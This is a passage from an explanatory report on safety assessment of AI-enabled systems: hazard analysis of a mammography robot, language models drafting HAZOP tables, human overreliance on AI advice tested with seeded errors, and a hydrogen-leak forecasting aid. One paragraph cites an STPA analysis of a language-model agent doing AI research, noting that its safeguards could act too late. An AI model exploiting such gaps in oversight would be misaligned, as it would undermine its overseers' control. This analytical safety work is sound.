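- trusting the automation too much;
- being physically or mentally unable to respond;
- misunderstanding an instruction.

As a result, the team tightened all 19 requirements and added 8. The first requirement originally said that the robot must respond to the radiographer's commands within one second. On its own, this could make the robot obey a command before the patient was ready, so the one second now starts only after the safety checks have passed. A new requirement makes the robot wait briefly after any change of posture. Another keeps the X-ray locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms. The researchers trace 13 of the 27 changes and additions to SHARD alone, 7 to STPA alone and 7 to both.

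Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and misread system states rather than from broken parts. This fits Leveson's argument, but the choice of methods partly explains the result. Two of the five guidewords are about timing, and the team used STPA only for human actions. An FMEA of the arms and cameras would have listed many broken parts. The finding is still useful to designers, because a team using only FMEA would have missed the early movements and confused users.

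The analysis cannot show that the new requirements work, because the team based it on a model of the procedure and on expert judgement. The team plans to run tests with users later. Some of the fixes could also create new problems. For example, a waiting period makes early movement less likely but may keep a tired patient in an uncomfortable position for longer.

### Prompts for a learned component

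Designers often use a learned model to estimate posture from thermal images. Standard guidewords were not written for such models, so a team should add its own prompts. The table shows how four such prompts could apply to MammoBot.

| Prompt | Question about the posture estimate | What a data scientist can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong but plausible output | What if the estimate is several centimetres out but looks normal on the screen? | Which postures the model confuses, and how large its errors are |
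| Input unlike the training data | What if a spinal injury gives the patient a posture that the model has never seen? | Which kinds of people are missing from the data |
| Late output | What if the patient moves while the model is still computing? | The longest computing time on the real hardware |
| Changed model | What if an update improves most estimates but makes some worse? | Which tests to repeat after each update |

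The guideword "value" covers wrong outputs in principle, but a group that thinks only of obvious errors will choose safeguards that miss plausible ones. For wrong posture measurements, the MammoBot team proposed plausibility limits, automatic anomaly detection and a second look by the radiographer. A wrong but plausible measurement passes the limits and may also escape anomaly detection. The main protection is then the radiographer, who has to notice an error in a measurement that looks normal.

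None of the 77 deviations concerns training data or a new version of a model, which may be because of who took part. A radiographer can explain what a wrong posture would do to the patient, and a roboticist how the arms would respond, but saying when the model is likely to be wrong requires knowing how its developers trained it. The group listed "misclassification", a blocked view and poor lighting as causes of a wrong posture reading. The last two are useful, but "misclassification" only repeats that the reading is wrong. A data scientist would ask why the model misclassifies and for whom. This matters a great deal for MammoBot because it is meant for people whose bodies and postures may be rare in ordinary data.

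*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) proposes DeepSTPA, a version of STPA that accounts for the characteristics of machine learning, because information about failures in operation is normally enough to find root causes only in systems without learned components.

The Moerdijk explosion shows why a hazard review needs a separate prompt for changed components. Tests had once shown that the reactor's catalyst did not react with the chemical that operators used to warm it. The catalyst's composition later changed, but nobody repeated the tests, and everyone went on believing that a runaway reaction was impossible. Similarly, when a supplier updates an AI model, users may still rely on tests of the previous version.

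Teams should also apply the prompts to safeguards. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives the example of an output check that suppresses correct answers. For MammoBot, a check that rejects unusual postures could exclude the patients who need the robot.

General-purpose models are harder to examine because they can do so many things, but a team can still analyse the system around them. Mylius applied STPA to a published scenario in which an AI company uses a language-model agent for its own research. The control structure included staff and software checks as well as the model. Mylius found causes of harm that an unstructured discussion might miss, such as safeguards that act too late, and could trace each to a particular command. No second team analysed the scenario without STPA, so the study does not show how many of these causes an ordinary expert workshop would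 have found.

### Using a language model to draft the analysis

Mylius also suggests that a systematic method would let language models do more of the work. Filling in a HAZOP table seems well suited to them because the table has a fixed form and many repetitive rows. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, Liang and Sin (2026) used language models to produce about 200 rows in 20 minutes. They had few industrial studies to compare the rows with, so they relied on experts' opinions of the results.

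In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, the same diagram of a chemical process and compared their output with an expert's worksheet. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the expert's text, yet only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Safety documents share a lot of vocabulary, so a model can sound like an expert while getting the cause or the consequence wrong. The models also proposed mostly procedural safeguards, such as instructions for staff.

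GPT-4o was already old when that study came out, but *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test on newer models. It collected 3,000 expert analyses from the car industry, all about cars that accelerate or apply torque when they should not, and tested nine models on 1,000 of them. Most models scored above 0.9 out of 1 for naming who was at risk, but none scored above 0.2 for describing the chain of events as the experts had. They often left out details that affect the danger, such as a slippery road or the distance to the car in front.

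The models did badly at rating the risk. Car engineers rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid the harm, then use a standard table to convert the three ratings into a safety class. Wu and colleagues scored the models with macro-F1, which weights rare and common classes equally and has a maximum of 1. The best model scored 0.261. A few simple rules, with no AI, scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

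The models rated some hazards too high and others too low. In one case, a person was crossing the road 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The experts thought the driver could probably avoid a collision, but the model treated the situation as almost uncontrollable and put it two classes too high. Overrating like this wastes effort. Underrating can leave a danger without safeguards, and the models gave 14.9% of the cases that needed special safety measures a rating that required none. This rose to 41.0% when the researchers asked them to reason step by step before answering.

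Stronger models have appeared since, so current tools may score higher. The tests also covered only one chemical process and one kind of car fault. Other results are more encouraging. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that language models completed STPA tasks with high accuracy on analyses that engineers and researchers had built. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, had a model write a system description for people to review before the model looked for hazards. This gave better results than an off-the-shelf model and took less expert time than a workshop, but the list of hazards was less complete than one made by experts alone.

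For now, a language model is most useful for suggesting extra hazards and filling in routine text. The team should list hazards itself before reading the model's draft, so that the draft does not narrow its thinking, and should rate the risks itself. It also needs to check how well the model works on its own kind of system. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) proposes using unpublished cases for this, because a model may have seen published ones in training. Its measures include the share of the experts' hazards that the model finds, the share of the model's statements that are unsupported by the evidence, and the time experts need to review the draft. Review can easily cancel out the time saved. If an expert needs three minutes for each row, checking the 200 rows that took 20 minutes to produce will take ten hours.

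## Overreliance and how to make it testable

The MammoBot team listed "trusting the automation too much" among the errors that could happen at any stage of the procedure. Such an entry, often worded only as "possible overreliance", could go in the hazard table of any AI system that gives advice, so designers learn very little from it. A team can make it useful by stating what users must still notice when the AI is wrong, then testing in a later trial whether they notice it.

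### What counts as overreliance

Overreliance means accepting wrong AI output, or no longer checking the output, because the AI is usually right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) treats overreliance as behaviour, distinct from trust, which is an attitude. A nurse who distrusts a pump may still accept its settings because the ward is busy, so a questionnaire about trust cannot measure overreliance. People who overrely may act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or miss a problem because the AI did not flag it (an error of omission).

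Ignoring good advice can do just as much harm. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite this case and sort the possible outcomes into four:

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | Correct use | Automation bias (overreliance) |
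| The person rejects it | Algorithm aversion (underreliance) | Correct rejection |

A user who rejected every recommendation would catch all the wrong ones but get no benefit from the AI. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore calls for testers to measure both how well people catch errors and how well they leave correct output alone.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) defines overreliance more strictly, as following advice on a problem that people would have solved better on their own. A radiologist who accepts an AI's wrong reading of a scan is not overrelying if no radiologist could have read the scan correctly. A team that uses this definition has to find out how well people do without the AI.

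The simplest measure of reliance is how often a person's answer matches the AI's, but this cannot distinguish people who rely on the AI from people who would have given the same answer anyway. Switch fraction is the share of cases in which people change their first answer to the AI's. Weight of advice measures how far people move a numerical answer toward the AI's. If a nurse first chooses an insulin rate of 4 units, the AI recommends 2, and the nurse settles on 3, the weight is 0.5 because the nurse moved halfway. Both measures require people to answer before they see the advice, which may make them more careful. A seeded error, which is an AI mistake deliberately placed in a trial, avoids this problem because the team only has to check whether the user notices it.

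### Why people stop checking

People with several things to do pay less attention to the one that rarely goes wrong. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) traces this explanation of overreliance to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who described it as a problem of how people divide limited attention. Paying less attention to a reliable tool often makes sense, because if it is wrong once in 200 cases, checking all 200 means 199 checks that find nothing. But it also means a more accurate AI can leave people worse at catching the errors that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

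People also anchor on the first answer they see. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which some participants saw the AI's suggestion before diagnosing a skin condition and others saw it only afterwards. When the AI was wrong, both members of the public and physicians did worse if they had seen its suggestion first.

Overreliance can also depend on how much effort and time checking takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. Ibrahim and colleagues give lack of time as one reason skilled professionals accept errors that sound plausible.

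Employers are responsible for some of the causes of overreliance. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in its summary of *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compares how the US Army and Navy ran their missile-defence systems and concludes that organisations with different training and procedures can use the same technology differently. A hospital's target for scans per hour also partly determines how carefully its radiologists check the AI's output.

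### What the hazard table leaves out

Listing "possible overreliance" as a risk shows only that someone can imagine the problem. Its size depends on how often the AI errs, how busy and experienced the users are, and what the interface shows them. Most of these factors are still unsettled in an early design.

Experience alone can make a large difference to overreliance, even though one line in a hazard table would cover both inexperienced and experienced users. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers managed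 82.3% and 45.5%.

A team can determine without a trial whether users could catch an error at all. Users need a source of information other than the AI and enough time to use it. If a design gives a controller ten seconds to reject a suggestion and the task analysis shows that checking it takes thirty, the controller will not have time to check.

### When two checkers are worse than one

Designers often defend an imperfect AI by pointing out that a person will check as well. Radpour (2026) makes this argument in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* for AI that looks for hazards in laboratories. Radpour assumes that a person working alone misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 40%. If their errors are independent, meaning the person is no more likely to miss a hazard that the AI has missed than any other, the two together miss 8% of hazards (0.4 × 0.2).

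The same calculation applies to the tool that marks possible bleeding on head scans. Suppose the tool misses 40% of bleeds, and radiologists miss 60% of those because they look less carefully at unmarked scans. Then 24% of all bleeds go unnoticed (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24), whereas the radiologists would have missed only 20% without the tool.

If *m* is the share of the tool's misses that the radiologist also misses, the pair does as well as the radiologist alone when 0.4 × *m* = 0.2, or *m* = 0.5.

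| Share of the AI's misses that the person also misses | Share of all problems that go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 8% |
| 50% | 20%, the same as the person alone |
| 60% | 24% |
| 100% (the person never checks) | 40% |

If the tool missed only 10% of bleeds, even a radiologist who never checked its results would miss only 10%. So in this simple model, overreliance can lead a radiologist with the tool to miss more bleeds than one working alone only if the tool misses more than the radiologist does. If the tool misses fewer, overreliance still loses part of the tool's benefit, because an independent check would have cut the misses from 10% to 2%. Overreliance may also change which bleeds are missed, and these may include some that any radiologist would have seen.

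The calculation makes four simplifying assumptions:

- The person acts on every correct mark.
- The problems that the AI misses are no harder for people than the rest.
- All missed problems do equal harm.
- False alarms cost nothing.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often lead people to disregard an aid, so radiologists may well dismiss some correct marks, contrary to the first assumption. If they dismiss 5% of them, they lose another 0.6 × 0.05 = 3% of all bleeds, and the break-even value of *m* falls to 42.5%.

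The second assumption matters when interpreting a trial because some bleeds are so faint that both the tool and the radiologist may miss them. If radiologists working alone miss 35% of the bleeds that the tool misses, then 14% will go unnoticed with the tool even without overreliance. To separate hard cases from overreliance, the team needs other radiologists to read the same scans without the tool.

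Radpour recognises that correlated errors, such as those of people who defer to a wrong AI, are the most dangerous kind, but expects errors to stay largely uncorrelated when the AI only advises. In medicine, however, incorrect computer prompts have made readers miss cancers that they had found unaided, according to research cited in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). Radpour's example of a tired researcher on a night shift also looks optimistic. The researcher finds half the hazards, and an AI that finds 70% reduces the share that goes unnoticed to 15%, but a tired person is probably also less likely to check what the AI has missed. For an early assessment, the 8% is best treated as what the design could achieve if people kept checking.

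### Giving people wrong advice on purpose

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations offered to half of the physicians.

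Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% of cases with flawed ones. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

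The effect on the flawed cases was probably larger than 14 points, because the average includes three cases in which both groups received sound advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show that the physicians would have done better alone, which Hunter and colleagues' definition requires. Other research suggests that they might have. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy below its level without AI.

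Kahn and colleagues found much less overreliance in a May 2025 experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds per picture to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They gave an answer, received a recommendation that could be right or wrong, and could then change it. On the easier rounds, where they could check the advice against the picture, they switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

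The researchers suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the difference. Skill at the task could also explain it. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is close to guessing. People who cannot do a task have little reason to stick to their own answer. A design team that wants users to catch errors should therefore ask how good those users are at the task as well as how much they know about AI.

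### Writing the requirement

A testable requirement on overreliance states what share of deliberately planted errors users must catch, under what workload, and after how much exposure to the AI. The table gives an invented example for the head-scan tool, using the miss rates from the calculation.

| Part | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | Radiologists find at least 70% of the bleeds that the tool fails to mark | They then miss 30% of the tool's misses, or 12% of all bleeds |
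| Good advice kept | They accept at least 95% of the correct marks | This adds at most 3%, for a total of 15% |
| Workload | They read the usual number of scans per hour, with the usual interruptions | People may check more carefully in a quiet test room |
| Exposure | They have used the tool for four weeks, with no more errors than it normally makes | Attention may drift only after the tool has proved reliable |
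| Comparison | Other radiologists read the same scans without the tool | Some bleeds are hard for everyone |

The team should start from the share of bleeds it can tolerate going unnoticed and work backwards. Here, it has decided that the tool is worth having if that share is no more than 15%. If the tool turns out to miss 50% of bleeds instead of 40%, radiologists must catch 70% of its misses to stay within the limit, so the team has to recalculate when the model changes.

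Seeded errors should resemble the mistakes that the model is likely to make, which is another reason to have a data scientist in the group. They should also be rare. The physicians in Pakistan received wrong advice in half of their cases, and the mammogram readers in 12 out of 40. Users who see that many errors may become more suspicious than they would be of a tool that is almost always right. However, a trial with rare errors needs many more cases.

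An early assessment cannot show that radiologists will meet the requirement, but the team can start testing before the model is finished. The suggestions in the mammogram study did not come from a real AI product, and a design team can likewise write plausible recommendations by hand and show them to users on a mock-up of the screen. Such a trial can reveal a weak interface, although it cannot show how people will respond to the real model's mistakes after months of use.

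### Which remedies work?

The most common proposal for reducing overreliance is to have the AI explain its answers. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. An outline around a suspected bleed might meet that condition, because the radiologist can look straight at the spot. It doesn't help when the tool misses a bleed, because there is no outline to check.

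Explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, 623 members of the public judged whether pictures showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. With explanations from a language model, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 when it was wrong. With only the AI's prediction and its confidence, accuracy rose by 8.6 points when the AI was right and fell by 14.6 when it was wrong.

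The 153 primary care physicians in the study did not lose accuracy when the AI was wrong. But their task was harder, and without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy by much. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes another study, of 457 clinicians, in which a biased AI with explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points and the explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias.

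Some recent evidence supports confidence displays. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

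The ratings came from three language models of different families, which avoids having a model judge its own output. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models still cannot express their own uncertainty reliably. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it does not show which helped. The rating models may also detect deliberate errors more easily than natural ones, which they might make themselves. A green light on a wrong answer could then increase overreliance, so the team should include wrong answers with a green light among its seeded errors.

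Forced checks make people think before they can accept an answer, for example by having them decide first or write down why the AI might be wrong. In single decisions, these checks have reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations have, according to *AI Watchdog*, but three of them failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective checks frustrating or cumbersome, so busy staff may try to bypass them.

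The advice to let people decide before they see the AI's opinion has mixed support. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

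This may be consistent with Xu and colleagues, who found that seeing the AI's output first did harm when the AI was wrong. The AI in Everett and colleagues' trial scored nearly 90% on its own, so anchoring on it usually helped. A team should therefore choose the order based on how often the AI will be wrong and how much harm each error would do.

Everett and colleagues also found that the AI anchored on the clinicians' diagnoses. When it received their three diagnoses first, the list it was meant to produce independently contained all three in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when it produced its list first. Anchoring makes the AI's list a poor check on the clinicians' diagnoses. Designers can prevent this by having the AI compute its answer before it receives the user's.

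Regular practice without the AI could keep users good enough at the task to recognise a mistake, and it may slow the loss of skill over months. The evidence for this is indirect. Medical students deferred to wrong AI advice more than experienced physicians did, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about the published version of the study by Xu and colleagues. But even very experienced radiologists did badly in the mammogram study when given wrong suggestions. Practice without the AI also gives people no experience of the AI's mistakes, and an organisation has to accept slower or less accurate work during the practice.

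Hunter and colleagues propose reliance drills, in which an organisation occasionally puts a deliberate mistake into the AI's output during normal work, much as companies send their own staff fake scam emails. The organisation would first choose the kind of mistake and assess the risk, then run the drill, check for harm, and help users who missed the mistake. In their example, an AI drafts doctors' emails to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a small but important medical error. If a doctor tries to send a draft with the error, the system blocks the email and tells the doctor.

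At that rate, a doctor who sends 50 emails a day would encounter a drill about once every 20 working days, so it would take a long time to learn much about any one person. More frequent drills would give better data but could make staff anxious or too sceptical of good advice. Hunter and colleagues recommend discussing each drill with the user afterwards and, where a mistake could be catastrophic, running drills only in a separate training environment.

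There is little evidence yet on whether drills work. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial with about 150 medical students, who would answer questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills followed by feedback. If the students given drills did worse overall than those with AI alone, the drills might have made them too distrustful of the AI.

A team that wants to run drills later should tell the designers now, because the system must be able to insert a mistake and stop it from reaching a patient. That function needs its own rows in the HAZOP table. For example, under "not done", the group would ask what happens if the system inserts the mistake but fails to block the email.

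## Unpredictable behaviour of the AI component

A team may have to choose its seeded errors before there is a model to study. Hazard tables often fill this gap with a phrase like "unpredictable AI behaviour". Safety engineers have good reason to worry about unpredictability. According to *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, their arguments traditionally rely on proving that a system is deterministic, meaning that the same input always leads to the same output. But the phrase in the hazard table covers at least six different problems, and a team can learn more about some than others on paper.

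### Six problems under one name

Some models give different outputs for the same input. Language models often do, because they choose each word partly by chance. Designers can reduce this variation, but a consistent model can still be wrong. A head-scan tool, for example, might miss the same bleed every time. *Artificial Intelligence and Functional Safety* (Wiggins and Hume) therefore lists variability and accuracy as separate hazards.

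A model can also make errors on input unlike its training data, such as a posture new to MammoBot. Engineers typically cannot verify in advance how a model will behave on such input, according to *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), which adopts the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 unchanged.

A neural network's decisions are also hard to explain. An engineer can trace ordinary software's decisions through its code, but a neural network's decisions depend on a great many numbers set during training. After a wrong output, the team may not know the cause or which other cases it affects.

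The model may also change, because a supplier can replace it with a new version or it can keep learning during use. Wiggins and Hume give the example of a pipeline where an AI gradually adapts to changes in flow, pressure and temperature. It may then trigger the safety system more or less often, so the assumptions in the original assessment are valid only for a limited time.

Finally, users may be unable to tell when the AI will fail, even if its designers can. They may also mistake correct behaviour for a fault. In an example from TR 5469, a self-driving car slows down for black ice. The driver has not noticed the ice, does not understand why the car has slowed, and takes over.

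| Problem | What a design document can reveal | What needs a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Random output | Whether the type of model or its settings involve chance | How much the output varies, and whether the variation matters |
| Errors on unfamiliar input | Conditions of use that are missing from the planned training data | How large the errors are, and whether any warning comes with them |
| Opaque reasons | How complex the model is, and what the system will record for investigators | Whether explanations match what the model computes |
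| Change after an update | Who can change the model, and who has to approve it | Which cases the new version gets wrong that the old one got right |
| Learning during use | Whether the model learns in service, from what, and within what limits | How far and how fast its behaviour changes |
| Users cannot tell when it will fail | What users will learn about its limits from the screen and their training | Whether real users can pick out the cases it gets wrong |

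### Forecasting a hydrogen leak

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents an initial design for an AI aid for people who refuel ships with compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen has no colour or smell, ignites very easily, and can burn at concentrations from 4% to 75% in air. Today's sensors show only the current concentration, and an automatic shutdown stops the refuelling when the concentration reaches 4%, which is expensive and disruptive. The aid forecasts how a leak will spread so that operators can act earlier, for example by slowing the refuelling or turning on ventilation.

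The system first uses seven small neural networks to estimate how fast the hydrogen is leaking. They update the estimate for ten seconds after a sensor first detects the gas, then keep it fixed for the rest of the leak. A second model, a Gaussian process, uses the estimate to forecast the hydrogen concentration at each point in the room. It also gives an interval around each forecast, which should widen where the model has little data.

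The data came from 32 tests, of which 22 were real releases of hydrogen in a 5.8-metre channel and 10 were computer simulations. Six of the simulations reproduced real releases, so only 26 tests were unique. The 32 tests produced about 182,000 usable sensor readings, but readings from the same leak are closely related, so the number of tests better indicates how varied the data is. Flehmig and colleagues sensibly kept all the readings from each test together when dividing the data into training and test sets. An assessor should also ask whether they kept each simulation with the release it reproduced. If not, the training set may have contained a near copy of a test in the test set.

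The researchers held back four tests for the final evaluation. On these tests, the average forecast error was 1.76 percentage points of hydrogen when the researchers supplied the true leak rate. Nobody knows the true rate during a real leak, and the error rose to 2.49 points when the forecast used the networks' estimate instead.

Flehmig and colleagues consider this increase acceptable, but an error of 2.5 points is more than half the 4% level that triggers the shutdown. Most readings in the final evaluation were also above 4%, when the shutdown would already have stopped the refuelling. The average error is therefore a poor guide to accuracy just before the limit is reached, when operators would need the forecast. The error there could be smaller or larger, so an assessor should ask for it separately.

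The researchers also checked how often the intervals contained the measured concentration:

| Stated confidence | Readings inside the interval | Average width, in percentage points of hydrogen |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.3% | 4.4 |
| 80% | 97.4% | 8.4 |
| 95% | 99.0% | 12.8 |
| 99% | 99.3% | 16.6 |

The intervals are wider than they need to be. Flehmig and colleagues argue that this is safer than making them too narrow, and that the intervals are still narrow enough to be informative. The second claim is doubtful for this use. The readings averaged about 10% hydrogen, and an interval of average width centred on 10% would run from 3.6% to 16.4%, which is too wide for an operator to tell whether the concentration would pass the limit. Intervals around lower forecasts may be narrower, but the table does not report them separately.

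The check also appears to have used the true leak rates. In service, the second model receives the estimated rate as a single number, so its interval does not account for error in that estimate. This matters most for large leaks, since the networks severely underestimated rates above 1 gram per second, and the data contain few leaks above 0.8 grams per second. The forecast concentrations would then be too low, and the aid would understate the danger when it was greatest. Later readings would not correct the estimate, because it stays fixed after ten seconds.

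Flehmig and colleagues measured the accuracy of the forecasts but report no trial with operators, so the claim that the aid improves operators' awareness is still a hypothesis. Operators might act sooner, or they might misread the map or wait because the forecast looks mild. The researchers advise acting cautiously when the interval is wide. With intervals like these, that could mean acting on almost every leak, and operators might start to ignore the aid.

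A trial would also have to establish whether the warning comes early enough. The researchers describe forecasts of up to 20 steps ahead. If each step matches the time between sensor readings, the operator would have at most about 12 seconds to read a map, choose an action and carry it out. The researchers call the work a proof of concept. An early assessment could fairly conclude that the aid "may give earlier warning", and list the operator trial as evidence still needed.

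### Designing for errors that nobody can foresee

Designers can limit the harm from a model's errors without predicting each one. They usually start by defining an operating envelope, the range of conditions for which they have designed and tested the system. Flehmig and colleagues base their envelope on the training data, which cover leaks of 0.04 to 1.27 grams per second from a single source in a simple channel. They acknowledge that the trained model cannot be transferred directly to a ship, where the space would probably have obstructions and powered ventilation.

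An assessor can find a serious problem here without running the model. The aid recommends turning on ventilation or slowing the refuelling, but the model has no input for either action. Ventilation changes how the gas spreads, and slower refuelling may change the leak rate, which the aid treats as constant. The forecast could therefore become unreliable as soon as an operator follows the advice. Flehmig and colleagues note that the model would need to be extended to handle these actions. Until then, the designers could at least make the screen mark the forecast as invalid after an operator takes action.

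Input checks catch clearly faulty data. In the hydrogen design, experts write rules to detect missing values, wrong formats and sensors stuck on one reading. A team can review such rules on paper, but the rules would not detect a sensor that reads slightly low.

A monitor looks for subtler signs, such as sensor readings unlike those in the training data. Checking whether the estimated leak rate is within the envelope is not enough, because the estimate may be wrong. If the networks estimate a leak of 1.2 grams per second as 0.7, the estimate falls within the envelope, so the monitor has to check the sensor readings themselves. TR 5469 warns that even then, simple limits on each input are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data.

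The design also raises a flag when the seven networks disagree. But they all learned from the same tests and differ mainly in their random starting points, so they may all underestimate the same large leak. TR 5469 suggests making redundant models more diverse, for example by using different training data or development teams.

The input checks and the monitor still need "concrete implementation", according to Flehmig and colleagues. An assessor should therefore record them as requirements and give the design no credit for them yet. Each requirement should be specific, for example that the monitor must flag 95% of leaks above 1 gram per second within ten seconds.

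Displayed uncertainty is meant to help operators judge each forecast, but a design document cannot establish whether it is reliable. The researchers tried two versions of the second model that differed in a statistical assumption about the data. The versions had similar average errors (0.0207 and 0.0176), but the first version's 95% intervals were too narrow and often missed the true concentration for leaks above 0.8 grams per second. A design document specifying "forecasts with 95% confidence bounds" would have described both versions equally well. The team needed a trained model to find out which version's intervals were reliable, and would need a user trial to find out whether operators over-rely on the displayed confidence.

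### What an independent shutdown makes it possible to conclude

The last safeguard is the emergency shutdown, which uses conventional logic and acts at 4% whatever the AI forecasts. The shutdown is a safety function, which means it brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. TR 5469 classifies an AI partly by its role in relation to such a function. The table gives examples of TR 5469's levels for hydrogen refuelling.

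| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | It works inside the safety system | It decides when to shut down (A1), or only checks the shutdown's sensors for faults (A2) |
| B | Engineers use it only while developing the safety system | It helps them write the shutdown software |
| C | It is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Its advice changes how often the shutdown has to act |
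| D | It is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because of separation and control of its behaviour | It forecasts hydrogen use for the accounts department |

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I with existing functional-safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods were known for Class III when the report came out. At level D, existing approaches to reducing risk are enough for all three classes, and the AI may keep learning in service. At levels A to C, the table in TR 5469 allows learning only during development and offers no adequate set of methods for Class III.

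Flehmig and colleagues place their aid at level D because the shutdown works without it. Level C seems a better fit. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers how often a safety system has to act (the demand rate), and the hydrogen aid is meant to lower that rate.

The AI affects the risk even though it does not change the shutdown's reliability. Suppose the shutdown fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If leaks trigger it twice a year, a failure can be expected about once in 500 years. If misleading forecasts stop operators from acting early and the shutdown has to act ten times a year, a failure can be expected about once in 100 years. Good forecasts would make failures rarer.

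Operators can also trigger the shutdown manually from the control room before the hydrogen reaches 4%, but a reassuring forecast from the AI might make them wait. Only the automatic shutdown is independent of the AI, but the AI uses copies of readings from that shutdown's own sensors, so the designers have to show that the copying cannot disturb the original readings.

Once those points are settled, an independent shutdown lets an early assessment conclude much more. The team no longer needs to know how often the forecast is dangerously wrong, which it cannot learn from a drawing. It can assume that every forecast is wrong and ask whether the remaining equipment keeps people safe. That depends on valves, sensors and conventional logic, which engineers know how to assess. A favourable result shows that the equipment limits the harm the AI can do, but not that the aid is useful.

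Independent protection also needs enough time and capacity. Wiggins and Hume recommend asking how quickly and how often an AI could hand over to the safety system, and whether the AI could overwhelm that system. For the hydrogen aid, a team could start by calculating whether the valves close fast enough in the largest leak it considers possible, even if that leak is larger than any in the training data.

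TR 5469 is guidance and sets no requirements. A planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set them, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* still listed the part containing worked examples as a committee draft in April 2026.

### When the component is a general-purpose model

The hydrogen model does one task with 29 sensors in one channel, so its designers can at least describe its operating envelope. A team building on a general-purpose language model has a harder job because users can ask the model for almost anything.

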